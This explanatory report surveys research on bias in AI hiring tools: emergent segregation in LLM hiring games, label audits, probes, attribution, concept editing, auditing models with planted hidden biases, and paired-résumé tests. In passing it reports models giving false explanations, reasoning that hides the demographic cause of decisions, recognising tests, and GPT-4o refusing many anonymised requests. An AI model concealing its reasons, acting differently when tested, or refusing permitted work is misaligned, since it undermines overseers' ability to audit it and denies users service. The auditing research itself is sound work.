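The full data set covers 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about 90% of its interviews did not lead to a hire. The researchers trained two models on the interviews from 2016 and 2017, then ran them on the later applications in batches of 100. After each batch, they added the results of the applicants each model had picked to its training data and retrained it.

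The standard model ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other model used a method called upper confidence bound, or UCB:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × B

B = √[ (x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄) ]

Here x is the list of an applicant's features, x̄ is the average list, and V measures how much past applicants differed from that average. B is large when the applicant has features that are rare in the records. For example, if the list has a single yes-or-no feature and 10 of 1,000 past applicants had it, B is 0.31 for a new applicant who has it and 0.003 for one who doesn't. After 90 more people with the feature enter the records, B for the next one falls to 0.095. The bonus fades as the model learns, and such applicants can then stay near the top only if their results are good.

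The standard model would have cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviews, while the UCB model would have more than doubled it. Both would have picked applicants more likely to be hired than those the recruiters picked. The two models did about equally well among applicants who were actually interviewed, whose outcomes the researchers knew. When each model picked its top quarter of this group, 14.2% of those only the UCB model picked had been hired, compared with 9.9% of those only the standard model picked, but the researchers do not consider the difference significant.

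Both models used race, ethnicity and gender as features, which could create legal problems for an employer. When the researchers removed these features from the UCB model, the Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and the estimated hiring rate declined slightly. They also added a quota to the standard model so that its selections matched the makeup of the applicant pool. Its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters', apparently because the quota required a steady number from each group even when the strength of the applicants varied from batch to batch.

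A simulation showed that a standard model can be slow to correct outdated predictions. The researchers altered the data so that Black applicants became steadily stronger during 2018, until every one of them would have been hired if interviewed. The UCB model soon selected many more of them. The standard model eventually caught up, but took much longer because it selected few Black applicants and so got little data showing the improvement. In the student society example, the model selects no members, so it would never catch up.

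The study tested both models on historical records and used neither in actual hiring. Each model could learn only from applicants whom the company's recruiters had also interviewed, which probably slowed its learning. Both models were forms of logistic regression on coded features, so the results do not show how well the method would work with a fine-tuned language model reading free text. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) proposes a related approach for hiring tools, which flags candidates whose results are unreliable and explores what would happen if the decision were different.

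More interviews won't correct the error if the interviewers are biased. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) models a company whose past hires influence how it judges new candidates, because people favor others like themselves. The paper proves a limit on how well any algorithm can choose under these conditions, even one given the exact form of the bias.

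### Biases formed through use

A language model can also develop a bias that was in neither its training data nor the employer's records. Wu, Liu and colleagues reported this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), after giving models a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people.

The player fills 40 vacancies in a fictional city. Each round has one job and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player hires one applicant and learns immediately whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job, but the player doesn't know that.

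The jobs fall into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. The researchers measured segregation with a stratification index:

SI = 2 − average H(p)

where p is the distribution of one group's hires over the four job types, and H is its entropy in bits, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly and 2 if each group holds only one type of job. Fair random hiring scored 0.25, human players 0.84 and the leading models 1.39 on average. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Newer and larger models tended to segregate more than older and smaller ones.

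The models generalized from very few results. In Tech Brew's example, after learning that one hire had failed as a doctor, a model stopped hiring people from that person's group as doctors and made them janitors instead. Since most hires succeeded, little prompted the models to change their early choices. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) had described how people can form false stereotypes in a similar way.

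The group that ended up in a given type of job usually changed between runs, which suggests that the models formed these associations during the game. But Claude Sonnet 4's assignments varied much less when it answered without step-by-step reasoning, so a fixed preference for certain names or positions in the list may have contributed in that case.

An inherited bias is in the model's weights before the first applicant arrives, so a test before release can find it. In the game, the weights never changed, and the bias came from the earlier hires and their results in the conversation. Two employers using the same model could therefore end up with opposite biases. A tool that scores each résumé in a fresh conversation cannot form a bias this way, but one that keeps notes on past hires might. If a vendor later fine-tuned a model on those hires, the bias could enter its weights.

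In the game, the models had only group labels to tell candidates apart, whereas real résumés contain more information. In a related task about resettling refugees, adding age and education reduced segregation by group for most models. Adding hair color and tattoo shape helped less. In the hiring game, raising the models' temperature, which makes their output more random, made little difference. Telling them to count diversity as part of the goal worked best, and nearly all of them then produced less segregation than random hiring would. Wu and colleagues warn that this instruction can reduce the number of successful hires if the groups really differ in qualifications such as education.

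## Checking the training data and the model's internals before release

Outsiders can test a screening tool only by submitting applications and comparing the results. The developer can also examine the training records and the model's internal numbers before the tool scores any real applicants. Checking the records first makes sense because it doesn't require a trained model.

### Auditing the labels

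The usual method is a regression, which estimates how each factor relates to the decision while holding the others constant. In its simplest form,

P(advanced) = α + β·Q + γ·G

where Q is a list of job-related qualifications and G is 1 for applicants from group B and 0 for those from group A. The coefficient γ is the difference in the chance of advancing between people with the same recorded qualifications. In the earlier example, recruiters advanced 40% of group A and 28% of the equally qualified group B, so γ is −12 percentage points. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −16 to −8. With 100 in each, it runs from −25 to +1, so a small employer could miss a gap this large. The developer needs to know each applicant's group for this audit, even if the model never receives it.

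A single coefficient for race or gender can average over differences in treatment that depend on the applicant's qualifications or the job. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a stronger résumé helped applicants with white names more than those with Black names. A regression shows this difference only if it lets the value of a qualification vary by group. When Wang, Shen and Thaler ran a similar regression on language models' choices, the instruction-tuned models favored women more as the occupation's wage rose.

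Because Wang, Shen and Thaler invented their candidates, no hidden difference in ability could distort the group coefficient, γ. Real hiring records omit some information about applicants, which can distort it. Suppose a license raises an applicant's chance of advancing by 20 percentage points, and 50% of group A hold it but only 20% of group B. If the audit data leave out the license, γ would be −6 points even though recruiters treated both groups alike. If the license were instead more common in group B by the same margin, leaving it out would hide a real 6-point penalty against group B.

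A gap with such an innocent cause can still harm applicants. If the model's inputs also omit the license, the model can lower its loss by treating signs that an applicant belongs to group B as signs that they have no license. It then gives lower scores even to members of B who have one.

Adding more variables can also make the audit worse, because some recorded "qualifications" are themselves biased judgments. Suppose recruiters rate each applicant's "fit", giving a high rating to 50% of group A and 35% of the equally able group B. They then advance 80% of the people with high ratings and nobody else. The advancement rates are again 40% and 28%, but with the fit rating in the regression, γ is exactly zero because all the discrimination happened in the rating. A developer should therefore run the regression with and without any variable that a recruiter or supervisor produced, and audit those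 variables as outcomes too.

Blind re-scoring avoids some of these problems. The developer draws a random sample of old applications, including rejected ones, removes names and other obvious signs of group membership, and gives them to reviewers who don't know the original decisions. If the recruiters advanced 40% of one group and 28% of the other, but the reviewers would advance 40% of both, the original labels are probably biased. If the reviewers reproduce the gap, the cause is less clear. The groups may differ in qualifications, or the reviewers may share the recruiters' prejudices and guess each applicant's group from the remaining details. Asking the reviewers to guess each applicant's group after scoring would show how well the blinding worked.

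An employer can also use a re-scored sample to estimate how many of the best female candidates a tool misses. Peña and colleagues did this with synthetic profiles, for which the correct answer was known, but an employer would have to rely on reviewers' opinions.

Tracing a bias back to particular records is harder. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's output. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) tests it by adding 150 gender-biased biographies to 10,000 ordinary ones. Biased hiring labels may be harder to find this way. In the example, 120 members of group B were wrongly rejected, but each record looks like an ordinary rejection, and the bias is visible only in the total.

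### Probing for group membership

Once the model exists, the developer can test whether it still distinguishes the groups after any cleaning of the text. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers for a résumé and predicts the applicant's group. If h is the list of numbers at some layer, a typical probe computes

P(group B | h) = σ(w·h + b)

The developer leaves the model alone, trains only w and b on some of the résumés, and measures accuracy on the rest.

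A successful probe shows that the model's internals contain information about group membership, but the model may not use it. In a layer with only two numbers, one for skill and one for group, a probe that reads the second number would identify everyone's group perfectly. The probe would be just as accurate if the scoring layer gave that number a weight of zero, so that group had no effect on the score, as it would if the weight were large and negative, which would greatly lower group B's scores.

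*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) points out that, in a hiring audit, a model may detect demographic information that doesn't affect its recommendation. Peña and colleagues' two BERT tools are an example. A probe on the frozen language model's output would give the same result for both, although only the tool trained on biased scores favored men.

A failed probe isn't conclusive either, since the model may encode group membership in a form that a simple classifier can't read. Probes are more useful for comparing the model before and after fine-tuning on hiring decisions. If group membership becomes much easier to read, training on those decisions may have rewarded the model for encoding it, and the developer has a reason to look further. It is better to measure how far changing the applicant's group moves the model's internal numbers toward a favorable decision,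 as Wang, Shen and Thaler did for Olmo-3.

### Finding what drives the scores

Attribution methods start from the score and work back to the input. Integrated gradients, the method Peña and colleagues used, compares a résumé x with a neutral baseline x′, such as a text made up only of blank filler. It moves from the baseline to the résumé in small steps and adds up how sensitive the score F is to each input along the way:

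IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dt

All the inputs' contributions add up to the difference between the résumé's score and the baseline's. In the student society example, if the baseline doesn't include the society, membership would contribute −8.5 points.

Peña and colleagues kept the 20 most influential words in each profile, then listed the 30 that came up most often for men and for women in each field of work. In education, "children" was on the women's list but not the men's. The women's list also had "psychology" and "health", while the men's had "technology", "engineering" and "economics". Some of these words describe real expertise, so the developer still has to decide which are proxies for gender. Masking the suspected proxies and retraining the model brought the shortlist back into balance, which is stronger evidence that the words acted as proxies than the lists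 alone.

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 attribution variants on models that detect hate speech. The researchers used each one to measure how much each prediction depended on words for race, gender or religion, then replaced those words with ones for another group and recorded how far the prediction moved. The better methods identified biased predictions well. In one test on 4,000 race-related predictions, the half that one gradient method rated most dependent on racial words moved by 5.02 percentage points on average, and the other half by 0.09. When the researchers asked a large language model which predictions relied on bias, the corresponding averages were 4.42 and 2.35.

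Attribution was much less reliable for choosing the fairest of several models. No attribution method consistently did as well as swapping the sensitive words in validation examples and measuring the change directly. Integrated gradients became worse at detecting bias in models that had been trained with other gradient methods to rely less on sensitive words, so a developer shouldn't use closely related methods to reduce bias and to check for it. All these tests began with a list of sensitive words, but in a résumé without names, the words that lead to bias may not be on that list.

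### Editing the representation

A developer can test whether group information inside the model affects decisions by changing that information and seeing whether the decisions change. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using general-purpose models without fine-tuning them on hiring decisions. Their simplest tests showed almost no bias, so they first had to find a bias to remove.

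In those tests, the models were told not to discriminate and screened real information technology résumés with names that signaled race and gender. Racial gaps in the interview rate were below 2 percentage points for all four open models. Then Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and the description of its culture on its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever gaps appeared, they favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

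Asking the three commercial models to reason before deciding removed the measurable racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that test, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.) A developer should therefore test with the exact prompt, company details and selection rule that the finished tool will use. Reading the reasoning did not expose the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning contained no mention of race or gender for any of them.

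The edit, called affine concept editing, starts with short synthetic texts that differ in the race or gender of the person described. At each layer, the researchers averaged the model's internal numbers for each of the two groups. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u of length 1. The edit then changes the internal numbers v for every word the model reads:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

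Here v·u is the position of v along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the averages are 3 and 1, every v ends up at 2 along that direction. The part of v at right angles to the direction stays the same. Karvonen and Marks applied one such correction for race and one for gender.

After the edit, the gaps in all four open models were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5 points. Average acceptance rates in the unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8%, so the edit did not simply make the decisions random. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma 3 models and by 0.1 to 0.5 points for the other two.

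The edit also worked when a college, rather than a name, signaled race. The researchers took résumés without names and added an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored the Black colleges' alumni, and the edit removed most of that gap. A college can also suggest prestige or region, but the researchers had derived the racial direction from unrelated texts in which names signaled race, so the result is good evidence that the models inferred race from the college and used it.

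An edit that has no effect would be harder to interpret, because a model fine-tuned on biased decisions might learn to mark down a student society directly, without connecting it to any group. Removing the model's representation of race would then leave the penalty in place. Karvonen and Marks also note that when earlier researchers removed racial information from two smaller models, the bias fell by only about half and the edit worked poorly on new prompts.

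### Searching for planted biases

Researchers test auditing tools by training a known flaw into a model and asking an auditor to find it without being told what it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) did this with demographic biases in medicine. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to favor a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor then investigated 163 of these models. It knew that each model might be biased, saw ten of the model's answers, and could ask the model its own questions.

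The auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily, largely because of what the models wrote in their reasoning. They openly used the patient's race in 79% of the biased answers, gender in 44%, and age in 9%. Tools that examine or change the model's internals helped with race. One of them, which translates internal numbers into words, produced "Asians" and "ethnicity" next to "minimal" and "smaller", and the auditor correctly concluded that the model was underdosing. On age, a tool meant to make the model more honest made the auditor less successful. In one case it led the model to invent a lithium prescription, and the auditor investigated that and never tested whether the patient's age affected the answers.

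Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, planted rules that look more like a screening tool's. They fine-tuned 720 small models to answer yes or no from ten fields, following a hidden rule that used one to four of them. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the models had learned only to answer yes or no, the auditor was right 75.0% of the time without extra tools and 79.7% with the best gradient-based attribution method. The method helped more with identifying which fields mattered, raising accuracy on a standard measure from 61.6% to 78.4%. Three other kinds of tool for examining the models' internals gave no reliable benefit.

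The reason is probably the same one that limits probes: attribution scores depended mainly on whether a field was part of the rule, while the results of several other tools depended mostly on which field was being examined. When the rule used four fields, every method, including attribution, was right only about 57% to 61% of the time. Asking the models to explain their decisions worked better than any internal tool if they had learned to explain them truthfully, but made predictions worse if they had learned to give false explanations. Wang, Bau and Wallace later found that the fine-tuning had damaged the *Pando* models' general abilities. When they retrained 80 of the models, one of the tools that had failed improved most on the models that recovered best, so the ranking of methods may partly reflect how the researchers planted the rules.

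In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors such as flattery, the way a model learned its behavior also affected how easily an AI auditor could identify it. The auditor identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts through ordinary conversation and in 58.0% when a second model wrote many varied prompts for it. Most of that gain came from models that had learned the behavior by reading descriptions of it. For models that had learned from demonstrations, varied prompts helped less and tools for inspecting the models' internals made almost no difference. A résumé screener learns from examples of past decisions, so its flaws are probably among the harder ones to find.

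Auditors can find a bias without access to the model's internals by systematically changing the input. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had a language model read 30 sample applications and suggest factors that might sway the decision. They then added or removed each factor across many applications, counted the changed decisions, and checked whether the tested model's reasoning cited the factor. The method caught 85% of the secret biases they planted through a model's instructions, but a bias learned through fine-tuning could be harder to find. In hiring, the method found that QwQ-32B favored Spanish speakers for a job that didn't require Spanish, which an audit limited to race and gender would have missed.

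A developer can test its own audit by planting a known bias and checking whether the audit detects it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) includes such a control, in which the injected disparity was 0.5 and the audit recovered 0.48. For a résumé screener, the developer could fine-tune a second copy of the model after changing, say, 30% of group B's "advanced" labels to "rejected", then run every check on that copy. If the checks miss a penalty of that size, a clean result for the real tool is little evidence that it is unbiased.

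## Testing with paired résumés

A paired-résumé test submits applications that are alike except for a signal of group membership, such as the name, and compares the results. Economists developed it to test human employers, but it suits software even better because the first version can't influence how the tool scores the second if each is submitted as a separate request.

### The procedure

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, ran the test on real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, using the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview. They converted everything to text and removed details that could reveal race or gender, such as names, pronouns, colleges and mentions of a husband or wife. They then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders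 and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). They gave each version a name typical of its group, matching titles and pronouns, and one of three similar Texas universities, picked at random. The work history and the substance of the interview answers stayed the same.

Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated every version of the résumés from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). The researchers also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. This check matters because a model that can't tell applicants' race or gender will show no gap in ratings between groups, even if it is biased.

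The basic calculation compares versions of the same application. For application i, let dᵢ be the score of the group B version minus the score of the group A version. With n applications,

gap = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the tool only advances or rejects people, the score is 1 or 0, and the gap is a difference in selection rates. The applicant's qualifications cancel out because they are the same in both versions.

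Pairs built from the same application or job ad tend to give similar results, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated pairs. The simplest correction is to average the differences within each application or ad and use the number of averages as the sample size n.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* shows how an audit can mislead when the groups don't share the same applications. In one side test, rewording the instructions seemed to make the models score Black applicants lower, with a raw difference of 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the sampling had given Black names weaker applications, and when the researchers compared names on shared applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

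The starting résumés also affect what a test can detect. Tan and colleagues gave theirs small weaknesses, such as a missing secondary skill, because a perfect résumé can't score any higher, which would hide any advantage. If a tool only advances or rejects applicants, applications near the cut-off are the most informative. An employer can find these by first running its own old applications through the tool.

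### How many pairs a test needs

A test with 80% power detects a gap of a given size four times out of five. Without pairing, the number of résumés needed per group is about

n ≈ 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the selection rate and δ the gap. The constant combines 80% power with the usual 5% significance level. For a gap of 2 percentage points near a selection rate of 50%, n is about 9,800 per group.

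Pairing reduces the number because most pairs get the same result and add no noise to the estimate. If D is the share of pairs in which one version advances and the other doesn't, then

n ≈ 7.85 × D / δ²

When 5% of pairs get different results, a 2-point gap takes about 980 pairs. A 1-point gap takes four times as many.

The tester won't know D in advance, and it varies widely between models. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, it ranged from 2.3% for Gemma-4-31B to 15.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Detecting a 2-point gap would take about 450 pairs for the first model and 3,000 for the second, so it makes sense to estimate D with a small pilot first.

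*Bias in the Tails* (2026) points out that bias audits of language models typically use small samples, which limits their power to detect subtle effects. With 100 pairs and a D of 5%, the two résumés would get different results in only about five pairs. Even if all five differences went against the same group, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. An employer that tests 100 pairs and finds no significant difference has therefore learned little, and it should report the confidence interval with the result.

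### The fourteen-model audit

Gao and colleagues used 6,006 real US job ads and made four pairs of profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. To allow for similar results within an ad, the researchers recalculated each gap 2,000 times on random resamples of the ads. These are five of the fourteen results:

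| Model | Release | Said yes | Pairs where only the White name advanced | Pairs where only the Black name advanced | Gap in favor of White names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 points |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 points |
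| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 points |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favored White names. Of the thirteen later models, four showed no significant gap and nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Two of those nine gaps are no longer significant after correcting for the fourteen models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

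Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' later training caused it. There is strong evidence that recent models seldom favor White names, but the evidence for a reversal is weaker because it depends on a single older model, which approved nearly every applicant.

The average gap for GPT-oss-120b is close to zero, but the two names still got different decisions in nearly 12% of pairs. The differences went in both directions about equally often, so they mostly canceled out. The name may have affected these individual decisions, but so may chance, since the same request can produce different answers even at settings meant to prevent this. Submitting each résumé twice under the same name, and again under another name from the same group, would show how much of the 12% is due to group membership.

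### Why audits disagree

Other large audits reached different conclusions. Gaebler and colleagues found that models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. In further tests on GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, supplied only the résumé, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, or replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), they suggest the cause is later training intended to correct bias, though they did not test this.

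In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) used randomized résumés rather than pairs. They generated about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs with randomly chosen experience, education, skills and names, and had GPT-3.5 score each from 0 to 100. With so many résumés, differences in qualifications average out. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If candidates needed a score of at least 80 to advance, about 35% would do so. Compared with White men, the chance of advancing would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 points higher for White women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the researchers, reports that all five models in the final study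 scored women higher and most scored Black men lower.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models, on average, estimated higher salaries for men than for women with the same résumé. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with training in fairness. The average estimate for the male versions was 0.98% to 2.82% higher across all ten combinations of model and role.

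A difference between model generations can't fully explain these conflicts, because all four studies tested some version of GPT-3.5:

| Study | Signal of group membership | Output | GPT-3.5 favored, by gender | GPT-3.5 favored, by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Yes or no | Men | White applicants |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Name, title and pronouns | Rating from 1 to 5 | Women | Minority applicants |
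| An and colleagues | Name | Score from 0 to 100 | Women | White men over Black men, but Black women over White men |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words | Salary | Men | Varied by comparison |

The jobs, résumés and questions differed, and the exact versions of GPT-3.5 may have too. Estimating a salary, for example, is different from making a hiring decision. A model asked what someone will earn may reproduce the pay gap between men and women in the labor market, even if it would recommend a woman for an interview.

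In the salary study, the male versions of the résumés also contained phrases such as "technical lead", while the female versions contained phrases such as "people manager", which a reader could take as information about the person's work. Changing names and wording together can't show which one caused a gap, so Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and combined each type of name with each type of wording. With the models in the role of an ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns raised DeepSeek's estimates by 1.47%, and masculine wording raised them by another 1.03%. For Mistral the figures were 1.19% and 2.48%. For GPT-4o-mini, only the wording had a detectable effect.

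Another weakness of the same study is that its racial comparisons with the White versions may be comparisons with people of unknown background. When the researchers checked whether four models could identify the intended group, the models were almost always right for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but right for only 48% of Native American versions and 8% of White ones. Most of the errors were answers that the group couldn't be determined.

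Results can also differ depending on whether a résumé states a person's identity or implies it. Wang, Shen and Thaler stated race and gender and found that most models favored women and Black candidates. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* cites earlier work in which models responded more favorably when group membership was stated than when it was implied. A screening tool usually receives only indirect signals, so a test with stated identities may miss a penalty or get its direction wrong.

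Combining subgroups can also hide effects. In the data from An and colleagues, Black applicants scored on average only 0.07 points below White applicants, because that average combined a bonus for Black women with a penalty for Black men. A tester should report results for each combination of race and gender, and needs enough pairs for each.

Audits also differ in whether the model scores candidates one at a time or chooses between them. A slight preference can decide a choice between two nearly equal candidates, though it would barely change a score. An earlier study of charitable aid found that the same models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* tested for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet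 5.

The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, and their shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. But the study used only 12 base profiles for each field, so it provides little evidence about unusual résumés or jobs.

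The study also found that side-by-side tests can fail to reveal a preference. When the four candidates in a list had identical qualifications and ties were allowed, the models always declared a tie, including when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers got usable rankings by giving the four candidates different qualifications and rotating the names, so that every group appeared equally often at each level of quality and each position in the list. In those rankings, being listed first helped a candidate by 0.11 places, at least as large as any demographic effect.

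These disagreements limit what employers can conclude from someone else's audit. A model can favor one group in a yes-or-no screen and another in a salary estimate, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* warns that approval under one format does not apply to the others. Employers have to test the tool with their own prompts, jobs and output formats.

### Before and after fine-tuning

None of these audits fine-tuned a model on hiring decisions. Adapting the method to a fine-tuned tool takes one more step, which is to run the same pairs through the model before and after fine-tuning and subtract:

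contribution of fine-tuning = gap after − gap before

If the original model favors group B by 1 percentage point and the fine-tuned model disfavors it by 3, fine-tuning contributed 4 points against group B. Testing only the fine-tuned model would show 3 points, because the original model's preference offsets part of the change.

The subtraction is most useful when the finished tool looks fair only because a penalty learned from the hiring records cancels the original model's preference. If the vendor used the same records to fine-tune a newer base model with weaker preferences, the penalty could show up in the new tool's results.

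The change is harder to measure than a single gap because both gaps contain error. With 980 pairs, of which 5% get different results in each run, each gap has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the errors in the two runs are independent, the change of 4 points has a standard error of about 1.0 and a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 6. Detecting a change of 2 points would take about twice as many pairs as detecting a gap of 2 points. The tester should subtract one run's result from the other's for each pair and compute the standard error from those differences, which accounts for any similarity between the runs.

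The two models should also advance about the same share of applicants. A model that advances 91% has few applicants near the cut-off, so the same bias in its scores may produce a smaller gap in selection rates than in a model that advances half. If both models give scores, the tester can set each cut-off to advance, for example, the top 40% of the test applications. If they only answer yes or no, the tester can use each model's probability of answering "yes" as the score.

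A before-and-after difference also includes side effects of fine-tuning that are unrelated to biased labels. To separate these from the effect of the labels, the developer could fine-tune a second copy of the model on fairer labels, such as those from blind re-scoring, and run the same pairs through it.

### What name swaps miss

Gaebler and colleagues describe a tool that deletes names, pronouns and other obvious signs of group membership before it scores an application. Changing the name therefore doesn't change the score, and the test correctly finds that names have no effect. But the tool may still infer the group from the rest of the application. In their data, a simple classifier could still predict race and gender quite accurately after they removed the obvious signs, and removing them had little effect on the impact ratios.

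In the student society example, swapping names misses a large penalty. Most members belong to group B, and the fine-tuned model scores members 8.5 points lower. If a tester takes a member's résumé and replaces a name typical of group A with one typical of group B, both versions still mention the society, and both score 29.3%. The difference is zero for every pair, even though the penalty greatly reduces group B's chances. Running the pairs before and after fine-tuning doesn't reveal the penalty either, because both résumés in each pair mention the society.

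Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 résumés in Japanese format, each under twelve men's and twelve women's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap, and the researchers concluded that gender affected the scores mainly through the name. The design almost guarantees that result, since the male and female versions are identical once the name is gone. It can't show how the models would treat men and women whose résumés also differ in wording or activities.

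Their results show that removing names works better than asking the model to ignore them, which made no meaningful difference. But GPT-4o refused 42% of requests after a privacy filter replaced the names with a placeholder. Testers should count refusals, because a tool can disadvantage some applicants by failing to score them, even if it gives no one a low score.

To find a penalty on a proxy, the tester has to change the proxy, for example by making the applicant treasurer of a different society while leaving the name alone. The new entry should suggest the same skills and effort as the old one. Deleting the entry would mix the effect of the society with the effect of a shorter résumé.

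Testers can find details to swap by using the attribution lists and automated searches described earlier, and by checking which résumé entries reveal an applicant's group. Tan and colleagues removed details from their test résumés in stages and found that Gemini 3 Flash inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages listed, and gender mainly from hobbies and activities. Education deserves a separate test, because Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* that recent models had become less biased on gender and race but still showed significant bias related to educational background.

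Even a long series of swaps tests only the proxies someone thought of. It also tests them one at a time, while a real applicant may have several whose effects add up.

### Separating direct from indirect effects

*PopResume* tries to measure these effects together with a realistic population instead of identical pairs. Its 60,884 synthetic résumés cover five occupations. The researchers drew on US surveys and name records, so age, education, experience, state and name vary with gender and race roughly as they do among real workers. Models then scored each résumé for the job from 0 to 100.

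The method divides the total difference between two groups into parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Qualifications here are education and years of experience, and proxies are name and state of residence. Suppose men average 70 points and women 66, a total effect of 4. The analysis estimates what men would score if their qualifications and proxies were distributed like women's. If that score is 67, the direct effect is 1 point and the other 3 are indirect. To split those 3, the analysis estimates the score with only the qualifications changed back to men's, say 69, and with only the proxies changed back, say 68.2. Changing qualifications adds 2 points if it comes first (67 to 69) and 1.8 if it comes second (68.2 to 70), for an average of 1.9. Proxies account for the remaining 1.1.

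The distinction matters in law because an employer may be able to justify a gap that comes from job-related qualifications. A name swap holds qualifications fixed and an impact ratio combines all the causes of a gap, so neither can show whether a gap comes from qualifications.

The researchers analyzed 120 cases, one for each combination of the five occupations, race or gender, three résumé formats and four models per format. In 6 cases, the direct and indirect effects roughly canceled, so a comparison of average scores would have missed both. The gap came only through qualifications in another 6 cases and only through proxies in 6 more. Qualifications and proxies both contributed to the gap in 53. Adding a photo to the résumé noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

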